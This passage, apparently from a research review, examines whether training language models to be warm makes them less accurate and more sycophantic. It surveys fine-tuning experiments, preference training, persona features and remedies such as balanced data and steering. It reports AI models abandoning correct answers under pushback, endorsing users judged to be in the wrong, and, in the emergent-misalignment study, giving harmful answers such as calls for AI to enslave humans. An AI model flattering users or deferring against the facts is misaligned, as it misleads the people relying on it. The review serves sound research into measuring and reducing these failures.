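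Shi and colleagues have shown that comparing a warm model with the untouched model is not enough to isolate the effect of warmth. Some of the 7.43-point loss in accuracy could come from fine-tuning on ShareGPT, and for small models with heavier training, that effect can be as large as the whole loss in accuracy. Their stronger conclusion, that warmth is not the root cause, goes beyond their evidence. Distribution shift alone does not explain why warm models did so much worse than cold models trained on the same conversations, or why a warm system prompt made a model less accurate without any fine-tuning.

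The evidence on larger models comes entirely from Ibrahim and colleagues, since Shi and colleagues fine-tuned nothing above 8 billion parameters. Cold training lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy on plain questions by about 1 point and warm training lowered it by about 10, so most of the loss from warm training probably comes from the change in tone. For Llama-70B, the effect of tone is harder to judge separately from the effect of fine-tuning itself, because cold training improved the model's accuracy. Neither experiment establishes whether warmth itself, the accompanying informal register or the loss of directness reduced accuracy.

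### Related experiments

Ibrahim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and no other group seems to have repeated their factual tests with both a cold and a neutral control.

Cheung and Yang came closest to reusing the method. They applied the same kind of warm rewriting to ShareGPT conversations and fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but they tested safety instead of factual accuracy. Warm training made two of the four models more likely to comply with harmful requests, a change Ibrahim and colleagues had not found in their models. When Cheung and Yang also rewrote the users' messages to be sceptical and blunt, and had the assistant respond with calm warmth, all four models complied less often than before any fine-tuning. The effect of a warm dataset evidently depends on how the users in its conversations behave as well as how the assistant sounds. The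 models trained on the sceptical-user conversations scored 1.5 to 3.9 points lower on MMLU than the originals, but again there was no control fine-tuned without the change in tone.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had models role-play personas instead of training them. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas gave more sycophantic answers. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B but moderately negative in GPT-OSS 20B. Agreeableness is closer to sycophancy than warmth is, since an agreeable character is by definition inclined to go along with people and a friendly one need not be.

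## Why a friendly tone might bring errors with it

Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models were less accurate than cold models trained on the same conversations, so the change in tone probably caused at least part of the drop in accuracy. There are two main explanations, and both could be true. One is persona inference, in which a model trained on a style becomes more like the speakers who use it, including in ways unrelated to style. The other is preference training. If raters reward both kindness and agreement, a model may learn the two together, and later training for kindness may then make it more deferential as well.

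### Inferring a speaker from a style

If pretraining teaches a model to group similar writers into personas, as Joshi and colleagues proposed, fine-tuning on a new style can shift the model toward a persona that already writes that way. In its simplest form, the idea is

P(trait | style) = Σ P(trait | persona k) × P(persona k | style),

where the sum runs over all the personas the model has learned. A style brings a trait with it when the style points to a few personas and most of them have that trait.

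In one small experiment, a researcher had GPT-4o mini reword 848 excerpts from *Evolution*, an essay by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o mini also rated almost all of the reworded excerpts politically neutral. The researcher then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them and tested it ten times with a political compass questionnaire, which measures political attitudes. Its answers had become significantly more authoritarian, even though the excerpts were all about evolution. The effect was smaller when half of the training excerpts kept Wallace's wording.

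The experiment measured politics, not accuracy. Trump's style also identifies one man whose opinions are all over the model's training data, so nearly all the probability in the formula falls on a single persona. Warmth doesn't identify anyone in particular, since nurses, salespeople and grandparents can all write warmly. Suppose that 35% of warm speakers and 25% of neutral ones avoid contradicting people. Moving from neutral to warm would then make this trait only 10 points more likely. (Both figures are invented.)

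Joshi and colleagues' small models generalised a speaker's reliability from one subject to another only when reliable speakers in the training data tended to be reliable on every subject. Similarly, warmth should affect accuracy only if warm speakers in the training data share some trait that leads to errors.

### When one trait brings others

The best evidence that traits can change together comes from research on harmful behaviour rather than friendliness. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but its behaviour also changed in conversations unrelated to programming. On a set of open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave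 harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or called for AI to enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. Since the insecure code was identical with and without the request, the difference must lie in what it implied about its author. The same flawed code suggests a careless or malicious author if it is given to an unsuspecting customer, but a helpful one if a teacher asked for it as an example.

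The insecure-code models also scored markedly differently from the control models on TruthfulQA, so a change in apparent character can affect scores on a test of factual accuracy. However, a malicious model may give false answers because they are harmful, which differs from a kind model's reluctance to correct someone.

The effect also depends on the model. Betley and colleagues found that harmful answers rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, the model used in the Trump-style experiment, and were nearly absent in weaker recent models.

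*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looks for the mechanism in features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts. It reports that training on incorrect answers in many narrow domains activates "misaligned persona" features, including an especially influential one for a toxic persona. Strengthening or weakening these features makes a model more or less misaligned. In these experiments, training on errors changed the model's character. Persona inference can explain errors from a warm tone only if a change of character also causes errors.

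Persona vectors are a simpler way to measure such traits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, Chen and colleagues' method starts from a description of a trait and computes

v = mean activity when the model shows the trait − mean activity when it does not.

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Researchers could compute one vector for warmth and another for sycophancy, then measure the angle between them. If the vectors point in similar directions, pushing a model toward warmth will also push it toward sycophancy. But researchers could not tell from the angle alone whether the model learned the connection from human text or from preference training.

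Emergent misalignment does not depend on preference training. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on either insecure or secure code. It answered every question with code, so they placed the test questions inside a small web program. The insecure-code version often gave misaligned answers, unlike the secure-code version. The researchers advise caution about the exact rates, because insecure code and a misaligned answer are hard to tell apart in this format.

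Pretraining text is a plausible source of these personas. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the features that caused misalignment and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting the persona before any harmful fine-tuning and includes a test that separates it from style.

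All of this research concerns villains, a type that fiction has made easy to recognise. Friendly people who get facts wrong may not be as distinct a type, in which case training a model to be warm would not also teach it to make errors.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports an early analysis of human comparisons used in preference training, taken from the helpfulness portion of a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers labelled features of the responses and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and they also preferred truthful ones. Matching the user was consistently among the best predictors of their choices.

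Later work suggests that the preference is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three datasets, including the Anthropic one, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, and rewarding a model for agreeing with a user who is right does not teach it to make mistakes.

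Even a modest preference can have a large effect, because preference training amplifies whatever earns a higher reward. In the standard formulation, the best achievable model gives response y the probability

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the response's reward and β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic responses are over-represented among those with high rewards. Suppose that 30% of a model's responses are sycophantic and that each earns a reward higher by β than any other response. Training multiplies their relative weight by e, or about 2.7, and their share rises to 54%.

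The formula explains why kindness and agreement could both become more common, but not why they should become linked. Suppose that raters reward each separately, and that the model's kind responses initially agree with users no more often than its neutral ones. Preference training will then increase both, but kind responses will still agree no more often than neutral ones. There would be no particular reason to expect later training for warmth to increase agreement.

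A model could come to link kindness with agreement if raters especially liked the two together, or if the model stored both traits in the same features. It might also have learned the link from human text before preference training began, in which case preference training would strengthen it.

### Do people reward warmth and agreement together?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied warmth and agreement separately. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a personal conflict adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. In every conflict used, the forum had decided that the user was in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

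Participants rated the endorsing replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI again. Warmth had no significant effect on either rating, or on how much the endorsement convinced participants that they were right. The only significant effect of style was on moral trust (belief in the AI's integrity), which endorsement raised less when the reply was warm. These results support the claim that people reward agreement, but not that they prefer it in a friendly tone.

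Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models on posts from the same forum. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases where the forum had judged it wrong, so the agreement that people reward is common in real assistants.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* measures how readers perceive sycophancy, using eight questions that fall into three groups. Uncritical agreement means supporting the user's view without questioning it. Obsequiousness means excessive flattery and eagerness to please, and excitement means enthusiasm about the conversation. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had people read conversations with chatbots that had instructions to flatter users or to challenge them. These are the correlations between each group of questions and the readers' other ratings, in two samples of about 290 people:

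| | Empathy | Trust | Information quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Excitement | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 |

Readers who rated a chatbot as more empathetic also tended to rate it as agreeing more uncritically, but the correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. Ratings of empathy and obsequiousness were almost unrelated. A model could therefore seem empathetic without flattering people, though it may be harder to separate empathy from agreement. Because the same person gave all the ratings for a conversation, their overall impression of it could have produced some of these correlations.

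Unlike Cheng and colleagues' participants, these readers did not trust a chatbot more when it agreed uncritically. One likely reason is that they were reading somebody else's conversation, and people may enjoy agreement more when it is directed at them. If so, users' feedback on their own conversations should encourage sycophancy more than hired raters' judgements do.

People also like validation only up to a point. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote replies to people in conflicts, using five levels of validation that ranged from critical to extravagantly flattering. Trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as validation increased. But the more validating replies were also warmer in tone, so the experiment doesn't show whether agreement alone caused the rise or the fall.

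### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

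OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' positive response.

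This is the clearest real example of user feedback apparently making an assistant more sycophantic. But the update included other changes, such as how the model used memory and recent data, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The company reported no figures on factual accuracy, so we can't tell from this episode whether the model made more mistakes on ordinary questions.

### When sycophancy appears in training

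If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. It measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it agreed with a user's opinion, and how often it protected a user's self-image when giving advice. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

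| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
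| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions. It came from a final training stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

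Preference training may still have had an indirect effect. Much of the SFT data came from more advanced models that had already been through preference training, so the smaller models may have learned sycophancy by copying them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

They also used the models' internal activity to score the training data for sycophancy. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets, and those related to personas tended to score higher than others. High-scoring datasets tended to contain subjective statements and words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while low-scoring ones were drier and more factual. This fits the idea that a cheerful style and sycophancy are connected inside the model. However, the score may partly measure cheerfulness, so these results do not show that cheerful training text makes models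 agree with false claims.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one set-up, they put a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured

push = (model's lead for its own answer without the suggestion) − (its lead with the suggestion),

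where the lead is the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the suggested one. The suggestion can change the answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

Every base model moved toward the suggested answer, and a suggestion from a professor moved it more than one from a stranger with a record of mistakes. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources. But merely writing "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so part of this apparent deference is a response to the letter itself.

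In the other set-up, the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version tested, including those trained only with SFT, abandoned correct answers more often than its base model. Preference training then reduced the problem in Tülu 3 but worsened it in OLMo 2.

Yang and colleagues' base models abandoned correct answers much more often than Yao and colleagues' did, but they faced stronger pressure, including invented justifications and citations. They also answered in free text, which base models often garble, whereas Yao and colleagues read only the letter of the chosen option.

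Language models may begin to follow suggestions very early in training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which OLMo 2 began responding to suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. It also cites evidence that internal directions for personas, including a sycophantic one, form during pretraining and can still steer the finished assistant.

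Preference training can even correct a fault that resembles excessive warmth. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied advice that offers reassurance instead of practical help. Someone who has lost a job and asks what to do first might hear that they are not alone, but nothing about applying for unemployment benefits. Raters ignored the purely supportive sentences in each response and judged whether the rest contained enough useful advice.

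For distressed users with a practical constraint, such as a deadline, OLMo 2 failed this test 52.3% of the time after SFT and 13.8% after preference training. These failures are omissions rather than factual errors, and they differ from sycophancy. Still, the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that raters always push models toward comfort at the expense of substance.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

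Persona inference has a narrow and a broad version. In the narrow version, which Ibrahim and colleagues proposed, warm speakers avoid contradicting people. The broad version adds that they are less careful or less well informed about facts in general. The table compares both versions with an account in which preference training alone created the link between warmth and agreement.

| Situation | Narrow persona inference | Broad persona inference | Preference training alone |
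|---|---|---|---|
| Making a base model warm | More errors when users are wrong | More errors generally | No extra errors |
| Neutral questions with no stated belief | No extra errors | More errors | No extra errors |
| Plain but unfriendly prose | Depends on how readily its usual writers disagree | Depends on how reliable its usual writers are | No extra errors, perhaps fewer |

Betley and colleagues showed that traits can change together in base models without preference training, but they trained on insecure code, not warm conversation. Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy in base models but did not make the models warmer. A direct test would be to fine-tune a base model on warm and neutral versions of the same correct answers. Both versions should come from human writers, because an AI assistant that has had preference training might add deference along with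 the warmth.

Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models lost accuracy on neutral questions, which is evidence against any explanation based only on agreement with stated beliefs. The result also supports the broad version of persona inference, but less strongly, because Shi and colleagues found similar losses in small models after training that involved no change of tone.

Using neutral questions also doesn't completely rule out deference. Some TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption that a deferential model might accept. A model that has learned to defer to people may also defer when nobody has disagreed with it, as the warm Mistral-Small seemed to when it thanked a user for a nonexistent correction.

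Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models are a partial test of unfriendly prose. Their training responses were direct and emotionally neutral rather than hostile, and did not aim for plain wording. The cold models mostly matched or exceeded the original models' accuracy, so not every departure from an assistant's usual tone causes large losses. The result fits both explanations, since direct, neutral prose might suggest a competent expert and also involve less deference.

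Training a model to write hostile prose in everyday words would better distinguish between the two explanations, persona inference and preference training. Angry posts seem to be less reliable than calm ones in human text, so persona inference predicts that a model trained to sound angry could become less accurate, even if it also became more willing to disagree. If the link between warmth and agreement comes only from preference training, the angry model should be at least as accurate as a neutral one.

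Testing how models respond when the user suggests the correct answer could also help show whether a warm model's main fault is deference or general carelessness. If it is deference, the suggestion should improve the warm model's accuracy more than a neutral model's. If the model has become generally careless, the suggestion should help it no more than it helps a neutral model. Yao and colleagues' prompts include both correct and wrong suggestions, so researchers could use them to compare warm and neutral versions of the same model.

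## Ways to make a model friendly without losing accuracy

Developers can try to prevent these errors before anyone has settled what causes them. They can change the text a model learns from in pretraining, the examples or rewards in fine-tuning, or how the finished model produces answers. Researchers developed many of these methods for other purposes, so there is often only indirect evidence that the methods keep friendly answers accurate.

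### Restating the same facts in several styles

If technical passages in the pretraining data are accurate more often than accessible ones, a developer can have a model rewrite pages in other styles and add the rewrites to the data. Style then predicts accuracy less well, so the model being trained should be less likely to learn a link between the two.

In the earlier invented question, 90% of technical passages and 70% of accessible ones were right. Adding an accessible rewrite of every technical passage would raise the accuracy of accessible text to 80% and halve the gap. Also adding a technical rewrite of every accessible passage would bring both styles to 80% and close the gap, but it wouldn't correct any errors. Both calculations assume that rewriting preserves the facts and that the model doesn't learn to treat machine-rewritten prose as a separate style. Li and colleagues reversed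 a preference for newspapers, which suggests that models do respond to this kind of counter-evidence.

Developers already rewrite web pages, mainly because good text is scarce. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used a small model to paraphrase pages in four styles: simple enough for a toddler, like Wikipedia, terse and difficult, and as questions and answers. They then pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of original pages and question-and-answer rewrites. It averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.4% for a model trained on the original pages alone. On TruthfulQA, it scored 40.6%, compared with 34.1%.

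The conversational format did not make the model less truthful. In a smaller comparison, training on question-and-answer rewrites led to a TruthfulQA score of 41.4%, compared with 36.5% for Wikipedia-style rewrites. The higher score may partly reflect the question format's resemblance to the test, and Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have corrected misconceptions in the original pages. Rewriting 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU hours, four times as many as training the model, though developers can reuse the rewrites.

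*BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, reports larger gains from more varied rewrites. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 60% web text and 40% rewrites averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, compared with 56.6% for a model trained only on web text. The rewrites came from better pages than the web text did, so rewriting accounts for only part of the difference.

*BeyondWeb* also reports an experiment more relevant to friendly assistants, which raised the share of naturally conversational text, such as question-and-answer forums and customer support, from under 4% of the training data to 50%. The small model's average accuracy rose slightly, from 43.2% to 44.1%. However, conversational text such as customer support is not necessarily warm.

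The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) tests factual recall more directly. Its developers took an early version of their trillion-parameter model and trained it further on Wikipedia-type text in three ways, then measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes through the data | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.4% |
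| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.9% |

The developers compared the meaning of each rewrite with its source before training, but they still list preserving factual accuracy as an unsolved problem of the method. They rewrote their other large collections at most twice.

More recent results also favour varied training text. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares repeating one sentence about a fact with training on restatements, questions and implications. More repetition kept recall high but did not consistently help the models apply the fact or combine it with others. Results can be less consistent at full scale. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), rewrites of selected factual pages did not produce the expected gains in longer pretraining runs, which sometimes scored lower than shorter ones. The developers then rewrote a much broader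 set of factual pages. They attribute most of the final model's improvement on factual questions to the rewriting and to better collection of factual pages.

Restating facts evidently helps models learn them. But the comparisons in *Rephrasing the Web*, *BeyondWeb* and *Kimi K2* give each model one score per test rather than one for each answering style, so they can't show whether varied training text makes friendly answers as accurate as technical ones.

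The usual ways of rewriting training data may also be unsuited to separating warmth from error. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) lists established prompts for producing textbook-like passages, condensed versions, Wikipedia-style paraphrases, lists of facts, and questions with answers. A developer would also need accurate explanations in a warm voice, including some that correct a mistaken reader.

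### Whether style and facts move separately

Fine-tuning would be safer if it could change a model's style without changing its factual knowledge. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured how topic, style and facts change as a model trains. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. They also had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts in three ways. One changed only the topic, to finance for example, another changed only the style, making it casual ("So, there's this thing called myeloid sarcoma"), and the third changed only the facts.

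To measure style, they computed

style preference = average of [log p(academic version) − log p(casual version)],

where p is the probability the model gives to the whole text. An increase during training means that the model has shifted toward academic prose. They measured topic and facts in the same way, using the other pairs.

The models learned topic and style quickly. At the start of a text, where the effect was strongest, they had learned much of both from 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. Adjusting well under 0.1% of a model's parameters was enough. Learning facts was slower, required many more adjustable parameters and accounted for only a small part of the total change. A higher learning rate exaggerated the shift in style without helping the models learn facts.

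These results suggest that a developer should make a model friendlier with a small dataset and a low learning rate, and stop once the tone has changed. Limiting the number of adjustable parameters isn't enough to protect accuracy, however. Shi and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in each model, and the models still became less accurate.

The experiment also falls short of showing that style and facts are independent. Zhang and Wu found that topic and style shifted largely independently of each other, but they assumed that style and facts were independent within a topic. Testing this would require four versions of each abstract, to compute

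[log p(true, academic) − log p(false, academic)] − [log p(true, casual) − log p(false, casual)].

A positive value would mean that the model favours the truth more strongly in academic prose. This would be entanglement measured in probabilities. Zhang and Wu made all of the four versions except the casual abstract with false facts.

### Teaching a model to disagree kindly

If warm replies in the fine-tuning data mostly agree with the user, a model may learn to agree whenever it is warm. A developer can prevent this by balancing the data so that warmth doesn't predict agreement. For example, half of the prompts could contain a correct belief and half a mistaken one, with all replies correct and each group's replies split evenly between warm and neutral. A warm reply to someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia might say that many people think so, but the capital is Canberra.

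Cheung and Yang came close to this design with conversations between sceptical users and a calmly warm assistant, but they tested safety rather than factual accuracy. Shi and colleagues included 703 firm-toned examples in their task-aligned data, but Llama's answers still matched the user's stated opinion about 90% of the time, compared with 96% before training. Those examples trained the model to be firm instead of warm, so the result doesn't show whether it could learn to be both.

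Training on too many corrections could make a model contradict people who are right. The balanced dataset therefore needs as many examples of correct users as of mistaken ones, and somebody has to verify every answer.

Choosing a tone for each task avoids some of the conflict by limiting warmth to where it seems useful. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, this protected honesty under pressure better than uniform warmth did, but it did not consistently improve factual accuracy. After adaptive training on ShareGPT, all three models also scored lower for empathy on mental-health questions than they had originally, so part of the protection may come from being less friendly.

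Real requests can also mix tasks. A frightened parent asking about a medicine dose needs both an exact number and some reassurance. Shi and colleagues propose that future systems choose a tone, or a mixture of tones, for each message.

### Rewarding warmth and correctness together

Reinforcement learning can make a model warmer but less accurate if the reward mostly measures warmth. Factual recall fell after Shi and colleagues used an empathy reward that combined ratings of whether the response understood the user's feelings, expressed warmth and met the user's needs. The reward used the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. A separate quality term included accuracy, but the judge did not compare the response with a correct answer.

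How a developer combines the scores matters as well. In this invented example, w is a warmth score from 0 to 1, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Answer | w | c | Reward w + 0.5c | Reward w × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and wrong | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Neutral and correct | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Warm and correct | 0.9 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Both rewards favour the answer that is warm and correct. But when the model rarely finds the correct answer, the sum rewards warm, wrong answers, while the product gives them no reward. A larger weight on correctness would also fix the sum in this example.

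Either method needs questions with known answers, which are easy to find for trivia and mathematics but not for a conversation about a divorce. The model would have to carry the habit over from factual questions to personal conversations. Shi and colleagues recommend testing rewards that score empathy and correctness jointly, but they have not yet tested them.

Another proposal penalises responses that mirror the user's emotions. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) defines the reward as

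R = R_helpful − λ × max(0, similarity − τ),

where similarity compares the emotional tone of the user's message with that of the response. The suggested settings are λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, so a similarity of 0.8 would cost 0.05. These settings are theoretical. The penalty is also a poor match for factual errors, because a calm reply that endorses an angry user's false belief could avoid it completely.

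Penalising agreement raises a different problem, since users are often right. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) separates a model's general tendency to endorse users from how well it distinguishes users who are at fault from those who are not. Suppose that training raises endorsement from 80% to 95% for users who did nothing wrong, and from 30% to 60% for users who did something wrong. The model now endorses both groups more often, but it still distinguishes between them, so a developer could correct the change by reducing its general tendency to endorse users. If the model no longer distinguished between the groups, the same correction would only make it harsher toward everybody.

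### Instructions and steering

Changing the system prompt is the cheapest remedy, because it requires no training. Shi and colleagues' experiment with prompts also shows what it costs in warmth. Here, empathy is a judge model's rating of answers to mental-health questions, from 1 to 5, and honesty is the MASK score:

| System prompt | GPT-4o mini: empathy | Honesty | Llama 3.1 8B: empathy | Honesty |
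|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, no warmth | 3.67 | 12% | 3.47 | 50% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt | 4.34 | 44% | 4.67 | 38% |
| Warm only for emotional topics | 3.35 | 35% | 3.64 | 57% |
| Accuracy first, then warmth | 3.79 | 66% | 3.78 | 85% |

The accuracy-first prompt produced the most honest answers in both models. It also made them slightly more empathetic than the minimal prompt did, but the gain was only about a sixth of the full warmth prompt's gain in GPT-4o mini and a quarter in Llama. The prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics made GPT-4o mini less empathetic than the minimal prompt did, even on mental-health questions. Shi and colleagues think the model too broadly applied the instruction not to add "unnecessary warmth".

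Steering changes the model's internal activity directly, by adding or subtracting a persona vector as it writes. To make a model warmer without making it more sycophantic, a developer could remove the part of the warmth vector that points toward sycophancy:

w′ = w − (w · s)s,

where w is the warmth vector and s is a sycophancy vector of length 1. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the corrected vector keeps 80% of its original length. At 0.95 it keeps only 31%, so the developer would have to amplify it about threefold to push the model equally hard. A strong push can damage unrelated abilities, and this method works only for someone with access to the model's internal activity.

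Steering would also help explain the errors. If a model steered with w′ seems as warm as one steered with w but makes fewer mistakes, sycophancy probably caused the extra mistakes. If the errors remain, removing sycophancy may not be enough, or s may have captured flattery but missed quiet deference, because the vectors depend on the examples used to compute them.

### Answering first, then changing the tone

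A system can also write a neutral answer first, then rewrite it in a warmer tone. The warmer tone can't influence the original choice of facts, even if style and accuracy are linked in the model.

Suppose an exhausted parent writes that their old house has lead pipes and asks whether boiling the tap water for their baby's formula is enough to get the lead out. The system first reduces this to the neutral question of whether boiling removes lead from water. The draft answer is that it doesn't, and that evaporation can slightly increase the concentration of lead, so the parent should use bottled water or a filter certified to remove lead.

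A good rewrite might read, "You're clearly working hard to keep your baby safe. Boiling won't take the lead out, though, so please use bottled water or a filter certified for lead." It leaves out the detail about evaporation, but the parent still knows what to do.

A bad rewrite might turn the correction into reassurance: "Boiling the water is a great step, and a filter would give you extra peace of mind." This doesn't state that boiling removes lead, so a program that looks only for false statements could miss the problem. But the parent would reasonably conclude that the filter is optional.

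Errors can enter at other points too. The draft may be wrong, and rewriting it may change only its tone. The neutral question may omit something important, such as the baby. And if the rewriting model sees the parent's original message, it may defer to the belief that the first step left out. Giving it only the draft and a short description of the parent's mood would reduce that risk but make the reply less personal.

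If a is the accuracy of the drafts, d the share of correct drafts that rewriting spoils and r the share of wrong drafts that it repairs, then

final accuracy = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × r.

Suppose a neutral model answers 80% of questions correctly and a warm model scores 7.4 percentage points lower, roughly the average loss that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Even if rewriting never corrects a wrong draft, the two-step method is more accurate than the warm model as long as it turns fewer than about 9% of correct drafts into wrong answers.

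Models can probably do better than that on short answers, but the evidence is indirect. In Zhang and Wu's experiment, people judged that about 95% of ChatGPT's rewrites followed the instructions, which included changing the topic or the facts as well as the style. Maini and colleagues found that rewriting more than 300 tokens at once often lost information. The developers of *Kimi K2* split long documents into sections for the same reason.

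A final check could compare the advice in the rewrite with that in the draft, and send the draft if the advice differs. The process would then take at least three steps instead of one, making each reply slower and more expensive.

### How to test a friendly model

A developer who adopts any of these remedies needs to test whether it worked. For fine-tuning, the test should compare at least three models: the original, one trained on warm responses, and one trained on neutral versions of the same responses. A single model should write both versions, and someone should check that they contain the same facts. The effect of warmth is then the difference in accuracy between the neutral and warm models. For a prompt or a steering method, the developer can compare warm and neutral settings of one model, keeping the answers about equally long.

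To separate deference from general carelessness, each question should appear without a stated belief, with a false one and with a correct one. It should also appear in open-ended and multiple-choice form, because the results of experiments on warm training differ mainly for free-text answers. Three models, three belief conditions and two formats would give 18 answers per question, or 54,000 answers for 3,000 questions.

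The grader should see only the factual claim extracted from each answer, so that tone doesn't influence the grades. People should check a sample of the extracted claims from each style, since extraction could fail more often in chatty text. The lead example also needs a question about what the user would do next, because a reply can mislead without making a false statement.

The developer must also check that training made the model warmer. When Shi and colleagues asked people to rate empathy, the scores varied widely, but people generally agreed on which of two answers to the same question was more empathetic. Paired comparisons are therefore more useful than average ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people's choices in about 80% of pairs, so it could make many of the comparisons if people checked a sample.

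Companies could run the same test on every personality setting they offer and publish the accuracy of each.
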